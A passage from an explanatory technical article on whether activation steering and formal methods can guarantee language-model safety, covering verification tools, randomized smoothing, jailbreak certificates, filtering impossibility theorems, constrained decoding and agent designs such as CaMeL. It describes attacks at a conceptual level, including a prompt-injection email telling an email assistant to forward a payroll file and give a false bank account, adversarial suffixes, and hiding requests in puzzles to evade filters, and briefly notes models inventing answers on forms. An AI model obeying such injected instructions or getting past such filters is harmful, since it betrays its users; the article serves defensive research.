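Wolf and colleagues tested the predictions on Llama 2 13B and its chat version, with further results on Llama 3.1 8B. Behaviour followed the predicted curve, and a steering vector of size 2.5 turned the average score from negative to positive. Performance on knowledge questions and coding fell roughly quadratically as the vector's size moved away from zero in either direction. The experiments used plain harmful instructions and racist statements, not jailbreaks, so they did not test the paper's claim that steering can ensure a safe answer under "any adversarial attack".

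### The assumptions under attack

The vector size needed depends on the prompt. In the table, a vector of size 5 gives 98% safe answers to the plain request but guarantees only 60% for the jailbreak, which starts from a lower B₀. The paper's corollary obscures this because it is stated for prompts whose unsteered score is below some value γ, but the vector size it gives is sufficient only if the score is at least γ.

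In one theory, with β = 10, one adversarial sentence multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by about 22,000, while in the other, a vector with Δλr = 2.5 is only guaranteed to multiply the odds of a safe answer by 12. The numbers come from different experiments, and steering may do better than its guarantee, but an attacker can keep adding sentences while the developer's vector stays the same. Because the finite context window limits how many sentences fit, one very large vector could in principle be enough for every prompt, but it would make the model much less helpful.

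The assumption of proportional change is also hardest to defend for large vectors. Wolf and colleagues found that it holds approximately for small vectors, and they note that steady growth would be enough. But λ can vary with the prompt, so an attacker could look for prompts on which later layers weaken the edit more.

Separation must hold for every pair of safe and unsafe tokens, and it is most likely to fail under adversarial prompts. But the experiments measured only the distance between the average safe token and the average unsafe one, on three harmful instructions per model. The measured Δλ was only 0.1 to 0.3, while fitting the curve to behaviour gave 0.5 to 3. If Δλ is 0.2, the vectors in the table would have to be five times as large to give the same guarantee. A jailbreak can also change what a token means. If a user asks for the answer in code or in a fictional villain's voice,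 the words that normally begin a refusal may begin a harmful reply.

Wolf and colleagues reply that separation can be imperfect, because only a few tokens have much probability at any step. They prove a weaker bound that lets some unsafe tokens fall on the safe side, provided their total probability is at most δ times that of the safe tokens. Steering makes these misclassified tokens more likely too, so the bound holds only for

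r < ln(ε/2δ) / (Mλ)

where M limits how much they can gain and ε is the error allowed in the score. Suppose misclassified tokens have a total probability of 0.1% and ε = 0.1. If safe tokens have a probability of 50%, δ is 0.002 and the bound covers vectors up to 3.2/(Mλ). If a jailbreak reduces the safe tokens to 1%, δ becomes 0.1, the logarithm is negative, and the bound covers no vector at all.

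For longer answers, separation has to hold at every token, so the required vector size grows with the logarithm of the answer's length, which is manageable. Labelling the tokens as safe or unsafe is harder. In the encryption program, the same next word could continue either the backup tool or the ransomware, so no direction in activation space can separate the safe continuation from the unsafe one.

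Later experiments suggest that separation can fail even without an attacker. When Finlayson and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each activation with hindsight, about 4% of next tokens were still not Chinese. Some activations, mainly in the middle of a word, led to an English token at every strength they tried.

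## What a proof about a steered model would have to cover

A proof that a steered language model never gives a harmful reply would need a definition of harm that a computer can evaluate. It would also have to cover every step from the prompt to the arithmetic of the chips that run the model. Nobody has published such a proof for a language model in general use. Existing methods can provide parts of one, but mostly for much smaller networks or much narrower properties.

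### A formal property and a set of inputs

A verification tool tries to prove that a property φ holds for every input in a set X by searching for a counterexample, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. It proves the property if it rules out every possible counterexample.

For an image classifier, φ can be as simple as "the label is still stop sign". For text, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) replaces "harmful" with an oracle, a function that returns 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. The oracle could be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. A list makes the property exact, but it can miss harmful replies, such as a ransomware program that contains no banned word. With a classifier,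 the proof does not cover the harmful replies that the classifier misses. A human moderator can label sampled replies, but nobody can compute in advance what the moderator would decide about every possible reply.

Nazeri and colleagues also assume that once part of a reply is harmful, every continuation of it is harmful too. A tool can then stop at the first harmful passage. But a reply that quotes a scam message and then explains how to recognise it would count as harmful.

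When the oracle is a neural network, a tool can join it to the model and verify the two as one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems built this way. One network generates a picture of a vehicle meant to be at a requested distance, a second estimates the distance from the picture, and the property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the request. A proof of this property covers only the estimate, so the vehicle in the picture could still be at the wrong distance. A proof about a steered model joined to a harm classifier would have the same limitation.

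A proof also has to define the input set X exactly. Even 20 free tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 give about 10⁹⁴ strings, so a verification tool has to reason about many inputs at once rather than check each one.

One way to define the inputs a proof must cover is to turn each text into a vector and draw a box around the vectors. In a competition problem called safeNLP, researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, converted each one to a 30-dimensional vector and took the smallest box that contained them all. A verification tool then has to prove that a small classifier gives the same label everywhere in the box. Such a proof holds for every sentence whose vector is in the box, but most points in the box do not correspond to any sentence, and these extra points can make a true property impossible to prove. The same applies to a box of activations, which may include steered states that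 no prompt can produce.

The safeNLP classifier has about 4,000 parameters, roughly as many as a linear probe that reads a 4,096-dimensional activation. Proving a property of a steering probe over a box of activations is therefore feasible today. But the safeNLP proof starts from vectors that a much larger language model computed, and it does not cover a rewording whose vector falls outside the box. A proof about a probe would have the same gap, because it would not show which prompts produce activations in the box.

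Some certificates leave out X. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) assumes that prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration data, and states that its guarantee does not cover adaptive attackers. The guarantee is statistical in the sense used here, although it has a rigorous confidence bound.

### Every layer and both sides of the threshold

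The simplified model refuses when the projection exceeds 5. Suppose a lookup adds 4 to any projection above 3, and the projections for a set of harmful prompts range from 2 to 4. The model refuses the prompts with projections above 3, because steering raises those projections to between 7 and 8. It answers the remaining prompts, which get no steering.

A tool that tracks only one range has to use 2 to 8 for the steered projection, which includes values such as 6 that never occur. To get a precise result, the tool has to split the problem at the threshold and examine each side separately. In this example, it would prove refusal on the steered side and find a counterexample on the other.

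The number of cases a proof must cover depends on the design of the lookup. CAST checks one condition and applies the result to all its steered layers, so a proof needs two cases. If ten layers each had their own threshold, there would be up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, though many might be impossible. Nearest-cluster steering chooses among up to six directions at each of many attention heads, which gives far more combinations. The gate in DSAS changes smoothly, but a verification tool still has to bound its curve, which can be steep.

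Standard verification tools do not handle such choices well. Ladner and colleagues describe a database index in which one network's prediction determines which of several other networks runs next. Its developers found this "switch" inconvenient or impossible to verify with existing tools, so they trained a single larger network to replace them all. If a developer did the same with a steered model, the proof would cover the replacement rather than the system in use.

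After the lookup, the proof still has to follow the edited activations through all the remaining layers.

### Every generated token

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a positive probability, at least in exact arithmetic. If it samples from all of them, it can produce any text, so the claim that it never gives a harmful reply is false. A developer can either restrict the sampling, for example by always picking the most probable token, or prove an upper bound on the probability of harm.

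Such a bound has to cover the whole reply. If the probability of a violation is at most 10⁻⁶ at each token, the probability of at least one violation in 1,000 tokens is at most 10⁻³. This calculation doesn't assume that the tokens are independent, but the per-token bound has to hold after every text the model could have written so far.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, explain why certificates for classifiers do not extend to text generation. A certificate for the tenth token normally takes the first nine as given. If an attacker can change the third token, the certificate for the tenth no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker study attackers who tamper with training data, but an attacker who writes the prompt causes the same problem.

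Their solution divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and chooses every token by a vote among the models. An attacker who changes k training examples can affect at most k of the models, and so cannot overturn a large enough majority. In tests of models trained on human preferences, this method could certify that a limited amount of tampering would not change any of the first eight tokens.

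They distinguish this property, which they call stability, from validity, meaning that an attacker cannot cause a specified harmful output. Validity is closer to what a safety proof needs. For a reply about cleaning a kitchen, the proof should rule out a recommendation to mix bleach with ammonia, and it doesn't matter whether the reply begins with "You" or "To". However, someone has to specify the harmful outputs in advance to prove validity.

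### The arithmetic of the deployed hardware

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them, so Ladner and colleagues had to change the competition's rules. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the specification's constraints, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for disproving it. In 2026, a counterexample had to exactly satisfy the original specification when the organisers ran it on a fixed software setup. If the output missed the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result did not count against tools that claimed a proof. The organisers note that even their reference run uses rounded arithmetic, so borderline cases remain unresolved.

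Rounding matters most at a steering threshold. Many language models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the representable numbers between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart. If the threshold is 5, a projection of 5.01 rounds to exactly 5 and fails a condition that requires more than 5. Different chips add numbers in different orders, which can also move a projection across the threshold. A proof has to include a margin for these errors, or show that no activation in the set is close enough to the threshold for them to matter.

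Verification tools can also contain bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and it includes artificial problems with known answers to catch tools that claim to have proved something false. The proof must also assume that the steering vector in use is the one that was analysed. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) points out that proving how a steering vector was computed does not prove what effect it has.

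### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to follow a whole set of inputs through a network is to replace each number with a range. For a linear layer y = Wx + b, whose inputs lie between l and u, interval bound propagation computes

lower bound on y = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper bound on y = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. The lower bound combines each positive weight with the smallest possible input and each negative weight with the largest.

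Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each range from −1 to 1. A layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which both range from −2 to 2. The next layer computes z = y₁ + y₂, and interval arithmetic gives a range from −4 to 4. But z equals 2x₁, so its true range is −2 to 2. The property z < 3 is therefore true, but the computed interval is too wide to prove it.

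The method is sound because its ranges always contain the true values. It is imprecise because it treats y₁ and y₂ as unrelated, although both depend on the same inputs. In language models, a layer often partly cancels the output of the previous one. Interval arithmetic would not account for this cancellation, so the ranges would grow at every layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this growth in small networks by replacing more precise intermediate bounds with intervals. The final bounds were wider by about 4 to 6 in a four-layer network and by more than 700 in a six-layer one.

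A more precise method, CROWN, writes each bound as a linear function of the original inputs. In the example, it keeps x₂ as a variable, so the two occurrences cancel and it finds the exact range. It still loses some precision at nonlinear steps. A ReLU unit returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, so when the input could have either sign, CROWN has to enclose the unit's bent graph between two straight lines.

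If the result is too loose, a tool can split the problem into two cases, one where the input to a ReLU unit is positive and one where it is negative, and repeat this for other units until it finds a proof or a counterexample. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units split. Deciding such questions exactly for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

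The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its test problems ranged from changing a single pixel to slightly changing all 150,528 input values. A problem's inclusion in the competition does not mean that a tool proved the property. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a complete proof for one image in a classifier with about 3.8 million parameters.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify because attention multiplies activations together. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and up to 76,000 parameters, and they classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The property to be proved is that changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 does not change the label. It is much simpler than any property about the safety of a written reply. A language model with 7 billion parameters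 is also roughly 100,000 times as large as these transformers.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids following the computation through the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an input many times, run the classifier on each noisy copy and return the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the most common label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label has a probability of at most p_B, then the label cannot change when the input moves by less than

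R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.64. Raising p_A to 0.99 and lowering p_B to 0.01 increases R to 1.16.

The formula works because a small shift of the input changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the share of votes only slightly. The argument holds for any classifier, including a network of any size. However, the guarantee applies to the vote and not to a single run of the network. The tester also has to estimate p_A and p_B from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

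A developer could smooth a steering probe by running it on many noisy copies of the activation and taking a majority vote. The smoothed probe's output would then stay the same for any change to the activation smaller than some radius R. This guarantee would not extend to changes in the prompt, because changing one word may move the activation by more than R.

For text, researchers usually count changed words instead of measuring distance. They mask random words, classify each masked copy and take a vote. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, use a version that replaces the masked words with synonyms and discards copies whose meaning seems to have drifted. For a text of n words, of which each copy keeps s, the label is certified against d changed words if

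p_A − p_B > 2γΔ, where Δ = 1 − C(n−d, s)/C(n, s)

C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n, so Δ is the probability that a copy keeps at least one changed word. The factor γ limits how much those copies can affect the vote. It ranges from 0 to 1, and its worst-case value is 1.

If the classifier gives one label to 90% of the copies of a 20-word text and the other label to 10%, the gap is 0.8. When each copy keeps only two words, changing one word gives Δ = 0.1, and the condition holds for up to four changed words even with γ = 1. But the classifier then has to label each copy from just two words. When each copy keeps 16 words, changing one word gives Δ = 0.8. With γ = 1, the gap would have to exceed 1.6, which is impossible, so a certificate requires evidence that γ is well below 1.

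This trade-off is a general limitation. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) note in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that a smoothed model can be no more accurate than the original is on altered inputs, and must run many times per prompt. They propose a certificate that needs less computation and test it on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It covers random changes to a prompt, such as typing errors, but not changes an attacker chooses.

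### Smoothing against jailbreaks

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies smoothing to harmful prompts and certifies that the model remains safe up to a certain number of token edits. The guarantee suits attacks that alter a few tokens of a known request. A persona jailbreak may add hundreds of words, and an attacker can also rewrite the whole request, so both are likely to involve far more edits than the guarantee covers.

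Another defence, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a vote on whether the replies are harmful. Its original guarantee assumed that an adversarial suffix, a string an attacker appends to a request, always fails once at least k of its characters are changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this by allowing the attack to survive with probability up to ε, and estimates the values this requires by fitting a curve to measured attack success rates. The theorem is valid if the assumption holds, but an attacker can look for a suffix that still works after random changes, and a curve fitted to other attacks may not describe it.

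Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) avoid this assumption in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. To protect against suffixes of up to d tokens, their method removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d, and runs a safety filter on each shortened prompt as well as on the full one. If the filter flags any version, the method rejects the prompt. One of the versions is the original request without the suffix, so if the filter flags that request, the method rejects it with any suffix of up to d tokens.

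A steering lookup could use the same trick by reading the activation at several points in the prompt and steering if any reading is classified as harmful. The guarantee would then cover every suffix up to the chosen length, whatever the model's size. It would not cover a request that the lookup misses even without a suffix, such as one disguised as a coding task. Each additional reading also adds a chance of misclassifying a harmless prompt.

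### Certificates that failed when the path could change

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts, so a small change to the prompt can change which parts of the model run. *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether smoothing certificates hold in three such models with 14 to 42 billion parameters.

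They used two existing methods to certify the labels of 100 sentences from film reviews and 100 news articles. The certificates were supposed to fail at most 10% of the time. They then ran standard attacks that changed no more words than the certificates allowed. Depending on the model and method, the attacks changed the label of 33% to 39% of the certified film review sentences and 8% to 30% of the certified news articles.

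The paper attributes the failures to routing. In two of the models, more than half of the tokens switched to a different set of experts after the input changed. The proposed remedy first certifies that the router's choices stay within a larger pool of experts, then certifies the label for the network restricted to that pool. Attacks then broke at most 12% of the certificates on film reviews, but the method certified only 22% to 64% of the sentences, down from 86% to 96%.

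Routing may not be the whole explanation. The mathematics of smoothing holds for any function, including one with a router, if the constants in the formula are true bounds. These tests masked only 20% of the words, so no certificate would have been possible with γ = 1, and each certificate relied on a smaller value estimated from samples. That estimate can be too low if it does not account for texts that take a different route, though it could also be too low for other reasons. The tests did not include a model without a router, which would have helped separate these causes. Enlarging the pool of experts also raised the failure rate in one model from 6% to 48%, higher than the 33% without the new method. A sound certificate should not fail more often than its stated rate, however large the pool is.

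A steering threshold raises the same issue, though *CertMoE* does not test steering. The threshold acts as a router with two paths, one with the edit and one without. If a tester estimates γ from prompts that all trigger steering, the estimate may not hold for a reworded prompt that falls just below the threshold and so gets no edit. A sound certificate has to prove either that no prompt in the set crosses the threshold or that the property holds on both sides of it.

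### Certificates for whole replies

The methods so far certify a label. Written replies are harder to certify because even a single prompt has far more possible replies than a tool could list.

*BEAVER* (2025) takes one prompt at a time and explores a tree in which each branch is a possible next token. It keeps separate totals for the probability of complete replies that satisfy a rule, complete replies that break it, and replies it has not yet explored. If 70% of the probability satisfies the rule, 10% breaks it and 20% is unexplored, the true probability of compliance is between 70% and 90%. The rule can be anything that a program can check in a finished reply.

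Nazeri and colleagues use a similar tree to prove a lower bound on the probability of harm. To find harmful branches quickly, they compute a direction from the activations of harmful and harmless replies and steer the search along it. A poor direction makes the search less efficient but cannot make the bound wrong, because they weight each harmful reply by its probability under the unsteered model. Steering can therefore help with a rigorous proof even if it is unreliable. But a lower bound proves that a model is unsafe to some degree, whereas a safety proof needs an upper bound. Both methods also cover only the prompt that was tested.

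Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove an upper bound that holds for every prompt. They pair a language model L with a small guide model G, which they train only on text about the intended subject. L proposes a reply y of N tokens to the prompt x, and the system accepts it only if

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

where k is a number that the developer chooses. If the system rejects the reply, it tries again, up to T times in total, and then declines to answer. The probability that the system returns y is therefore at most

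2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The prompt x does not appear in this bound because the guide does not take it as input. An attacker can make L very likely to propose a particular reply, but the system rejects that reply if G gives it a very low probability.

For example, take k = 5, T = 1 and a reply of 20 tokens. If the guide gives the tokens an average probability of one in 1,000, then G(y) is 10⁻⁶⁰, and the system returns this reply with a probability of at most about 10⁻³⁰. If the average is one in ten, the bound is far above 1, so it doesn't restrict the reply.

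Emde and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B as a medical assistant and a guide with 184 million parameters. With a limit of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic reply in their test set, the system wrongly rejected 15% of medical answers. Its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, and to 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

The proof makes no assumption about how L works, so it would also hold if L were a steered model with any kind of lookup. This makes it the closest existing result to a guarantee for a steered model's text. But it limits the probability of each reply separately. If a forbidden answer has 10¹² possible wordings and the limit for each is 10⁻¹⁰, the limits add up to 100. Since a probability can't exceed 1, that total doesn't limit the probability of getting the answer in some form. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute this sum, because nobody can list all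 the forbidden replies.

A model can also stay on topic and be unsafe, since dangerous medical advice is still about medicine. The guide may be unable to distinguish a correct medical statement from its opposite. Emde and colleagues say their method is better suited to stopping a model from discussing other subjects than to aligning it.

### Compact proofs

Another approach is to find out how a model works and base the proof on that explanation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a one-layer transformer trained to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove the model's exact accuracy by trying them all. But the length of that kind of proof grows exponentially with how many numbers the model has to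 compare.

The model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can use this explanation to avoid checking every case. It shows from the weights that larger numbers get more attention and that the attended number determines the output, then bounds how much the rest of the model could interfere. This gives a lower bound on accuracy over all possible inputs.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, and more faithful explanations gave tighter ones. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that no explanation covered. Each step of a proof must allow for the largest error this part could cause, and these worst-case errors accumulate, although the model's actual errors mostly cancel out.

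A compact proof for a steered model would need a similar explanation of how the model refuses. The proof would take a few lines for the simplified model, but refusal in real models involves several directions, and later layers can counteract an edit. The explanation would therefore probably leave out far too much to give a useful bound. A lower bound on accuracy also applies only to the average over inputs, so some attacks could still succeed. To rule them out, the proof would have to show that the model never fails.

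*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from an existing explanation of a model, such as the claim that an attention head attends most to a particular token, and tests whether it remains true for similar inputs. The method represents these inputs with a shape that records how the parts of an input vary together, rather than with a simple box. In BERT-tiny, a very small language model, testing on sets of paraphrased sentences with this shape distinguished two attention heads that looked identical when the method used a ball around the input. The paper extends the technique to models the size of GPT-2, with some loss of precision at nonlinear steps.

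The table compares how far each method had reached by late 2026.

| Method | Largest model | Property | Inputs covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bound propagation | Image classifiers with millions of parameters; competition problems up to 138 million | The label does not change | Small changes to one image |
| Structured bounds for interpretability | GPT-2 scale | An explanation of an internal component stays true | Inputs similar to a given one |
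| Randomized smoothing | 42 billion parameters | The label of a text does not change, with a stated confidence | A limited number of changed words |
| Domain certification | 8 billion parameters | A particular reply has a very low probability | Every prompt |
| Compact proofs | One-layer transformers | A minimum average accuracy | Every input to a toy task |

Methods that analyze the internals of a network are limited to small models, while methods that scale treat the network as a black box and so can't use the guarantees that steering provides for activations. For example, the smoothing formula doesn't use a lower bound on a projection.

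### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers argue that proofs should nevertheless become the standard for powerful AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a programme for this with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

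This approach uses a world model to evaluate an output by its consequences, so it could in principle distinguish a backup tool from ransomware by representing who holds the encryption key. For a general chatbot, however, the world model would have to predict what millions of users will do with the replies.

Dickson (2024) criticises the programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* on the grounds that a proof's conclusion applies to the world only as far as its symbols describe the world accurately. Engineers can model a bridge well enough, but many of the most serious AI risks involve biology or human behaviour, which are much harder to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require modelling its effects on the human body, which is far beyond current science. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail.

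Supporters can reply that a world model does not have to be complete, because it can include uncertainty and worst-case assumptions where knowledge is lacking, like an engineer's safety margins. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for weaker certificates, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm, and for different levels of rigour in each component. But assuming the worst about an unknown DNA sequence or an unknown user means refusing almost everything, so this reply is most convincing for systems with a narrow task.

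The specification may also omit a type of harm. Testing has the same weakness, since testers look only for the harms they have thought of, and a written specification can at least be inspected. But a proof may lead people to trust a system more, even if it does not cover the harm that concerns them.

The time experts need to produce formal proofs used to be another strong objection. Dickson also doubted that AI would remove the main obstacles soon enough. AI has since made some of the work much less laborious. A two-person team used Claude Code to write vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 verification competition, over two months. Faster proofs and better tools reduce the labour, but they do not supply an accurate model of the human body or a definition of harm.

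Under the programme, a developer can prove properties of a simpler component that limits what the system may do, without proving anything about the inside of a large neural network. Steering can then make the model more reliable, but the guarantee does not depend on steering.

### Computational limits of filtering

Several theorems suggest that some filters cannot work, no matter how much data their developers have. These theorems are relevant to steering because a lookup that decides whether to push a model toward refusal acts as a filter.

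In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no program can correctly decide for every output whether its meaning is permissible. If the output is a program, whether it is permissible may depend on what it does when it runs, and it has long been known that no general method can determine this. They also point out that a user can ask for forbidden text in encoded form, or request harmless pieces and combine them afterwards.

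The usual reply is that a filter can reject any program that it cannot prove harmless, just as some compilers reject code that they cannot prove safe. The theorem rules out a filter that is always right, but not one that blocks every harmful program along with some harmless ones. Such a filter could reject so many harmless programs that the model becomes much less useful for writing software. Checking each output separately also doesn't prevent harm that arises only when the user combines several harmless outputs.

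Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) prove a different kind of limit in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They consider a filter that reads prompts and uses less computation than the model it protects. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which an attacker can construct harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The attacker hides the request in a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the filter does not. A related theorem describes a setting in which filtering the output is also infeasible.

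The theorem proves only that such models exist, so a developer's own model may be unable to solve the puzzles, or may have learned to refuse requests in this form. But models that reason for longer can decode more, so the gap between a model and a filter that uses little computation may grow as models improve. Giving the filter as much computation as the model would remove the gap that the proof depends on, but would roughly double the cost of running the system.

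Ball, Gluch and colleagues conclude that external filters alone cannot provide safety and that a model's judgement has to be part of the model. A steering lookup reads the model's own activations and can use the results of its computation, so this conclusion could support steering. If the lookup checks only the prompt, however, it acts before the model has begun to reason and is in much the same position as the low-compute filter. A lookup that keeps checking during the reply would still need to detect the harmful content in the activations, and the theorem does not establish whether it can.

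## Guarantees enforced outside the network

A language model only produces probabilities for tokens. Other software picks each token, then shows the finished text to a user or turns it into an action, such as searching a mailbox. That software can enforce a rule on every token or action without reading the activations, so the rule holds for every prompt, whether or not steering works. Unlike a lower bound on a projection, the rule applies directly to text and actions, but a program must be able to check it.

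### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding limits a model's output to a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are permitted. Developers mostly use it to get replies in JSON, so that other programs can read them. Before each token, an engine works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted string. It then sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity, as Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *XGrammar-2*, which makes their probability zero. A permitted token v gets the new probability

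P′(v) = P(v) / Z

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens.

Suppose an assistant must name one of two tools, "search" or "read", and each name is one token. The model gives "search" 30%, "read" 10% and "send" 60%. The engine removes "send" and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, Z = 0.4, which raises them to 75% and 25%. Even if an adversarial prompt raised the model's probability for "send" to 99.99%, masking would still set it to zero.

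*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that if generation ends, the finished text conforms to the grammar. X contains every prompt here. A reply cut off at a length limit may still be invalid, and *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not cover whether a generated program is correct.

The proof assumes that the engine, the grammar and the mapping from tokens to characters are correct. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) points to carefully engineered, peer-reviewed engines that let forbidden text through or blocked permitted text. It gives a computer-checked proof that, under stated assumptions, the core of one algorithm does neither. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only part of JSON Schema, the usual language for writing rules for output. None of them produced a valid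 result with a 369-field schema for company filings.

Constrained decoding now adds little time. In tests of function calling on models with up to 8 billion parameters, XGrammar-2 came within 6% of the speed of unconstrained decoding. The effect on accuracy is more disputed, because several studies found that models reason worse under a grammar. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, compared eleven open models with and without a grammar constraint, using the same prompt and format, and found that the constraint matched or improved accuracy. They attribute the earlier losses mainly to making models reason inside JSON. On a puzzle about the last letters of names, Qwen3.5-4B scored 72% when it reasoned inside JSON. When it reasoned freely and a second model extracted the answer, it scored 84% without the constraint and 87% with it.

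The improvement occurs because masking divides the probability of a permitted reply by Z at every step. Z is never more than 1, so every permitted reply becomes at least as likely as before. This helps if the grammar permits the correct answer, but it applies equally to any harmful answer that fits the grammar.

A badly designed grammar can prevent a model from refusing. *PhantomFill* (2026) gave models forms with required fields that they could not fill in honestly. Anthropic's Haiku (40 of 40 trials) and Opus (39 of 53) mostly avoided inventing answers by breaking the format and replying in prose. Strict masking would have made those replies impossible. Steering toward refusal also cannot produce a refusal if the grammar has no string for one. The only setup in *PhantomFill* with no invented answers and no format errors combined a frontier model with a form that included a way to decline.

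### Valid replies with harmful content

A JSON reply with a text field can contain any advice, including how to mix dangerous chemicals. Even a form with almost no free text can be harmful if the model fills it in wrongly. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) had four models turn 300 restaurant requests into orders. With the provider's JSON mode on, every order was valid. The table shows how many orders were exactly right and how many the model accepted even though the restaurant should not have carried them out, for instance because of an allergy.

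| Model | Exactly right | Wrongly accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 81.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0% | 41.7% |

When a customer with a peanut allergy asked for satay noodles, Gemma accepted the order. Li recommends that a separate program check each order against the menu. This program could reliably reject satay noodles for anyone whose order lists a peanut allergy. But the model also fills in the allergy list, and it made mistakes with allergies in 4.7% of cases. If it leaves out the peanut allergy, the order passes the check.

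### An assistant that cannot send email

Suppose a developer gives an assistant tools for searching and reading email but none for sending it, and connects the assistant to the mail server through a read-only account. A user asks which emails about an office move need a reply.

The model responds by requesting a call to the search tool. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model can only request a tool call, and the application decides whether to carry it out. The application runs the search and adds five emails to the model's input. One of them, written by an attacker, contains hidden instructions to forward the payroll file to an outside address and to tell the user that the deposit for the new office should go to a different bank account.

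Even if the attack succeeds completely and steering has no effect, a model with constrained decoding cannot write a call to a sending tool. Without constrained decoding, it can write one, but the application has no such tool to run, and the mail server would reject a message from a read-only account. The assistant therefore sends no email from this account, whatever the prompt, emails or activations. This guarantee depends on the server enforcing the account's permissions and on the assistant having no other way to send mail.

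Data can still leave the mailbox. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chat window can leak data by loading an image from a web address in the reply, because the address can contain private text. The developer can prevent this in software too, by displaying replies as plain text.

The false bank account is harder to stop because the assistant must be allowed to reply to the user, and a permission check cannot distinguish a reply with the wrong account number from one with the right number. Whether the user sees the false number therefore depends on how the model handles the email. Steering can make such attacks less likely to succeed, but up to about one in six unfamiliar injection attacks, depending on the model, still worked against *CounterSteer*, the defence that steers the text returned by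 tools.

The user may also be the one who intends harm. If they ask for a blackmail letter based on a colleague's emails, the assistant can write it using only the tools it is supposed to have. Only the model's refusal, with or without steering, would prevent this.

### Sending email under a policy

Many users will want the assistant to send email as well. Suppose one asks it to send Dana a summary of the emails about the move. The developer now has to allow sending without letting the attacker's email control it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by keeping the user's instructions apart from untrusted data. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, describe the design, which would handle this request as follows:

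1. A planner model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that searches the mailbox, summarises the results and sends the summary to Dana.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It passes the emails to a quarantined model that has no tools and can only return a summary.
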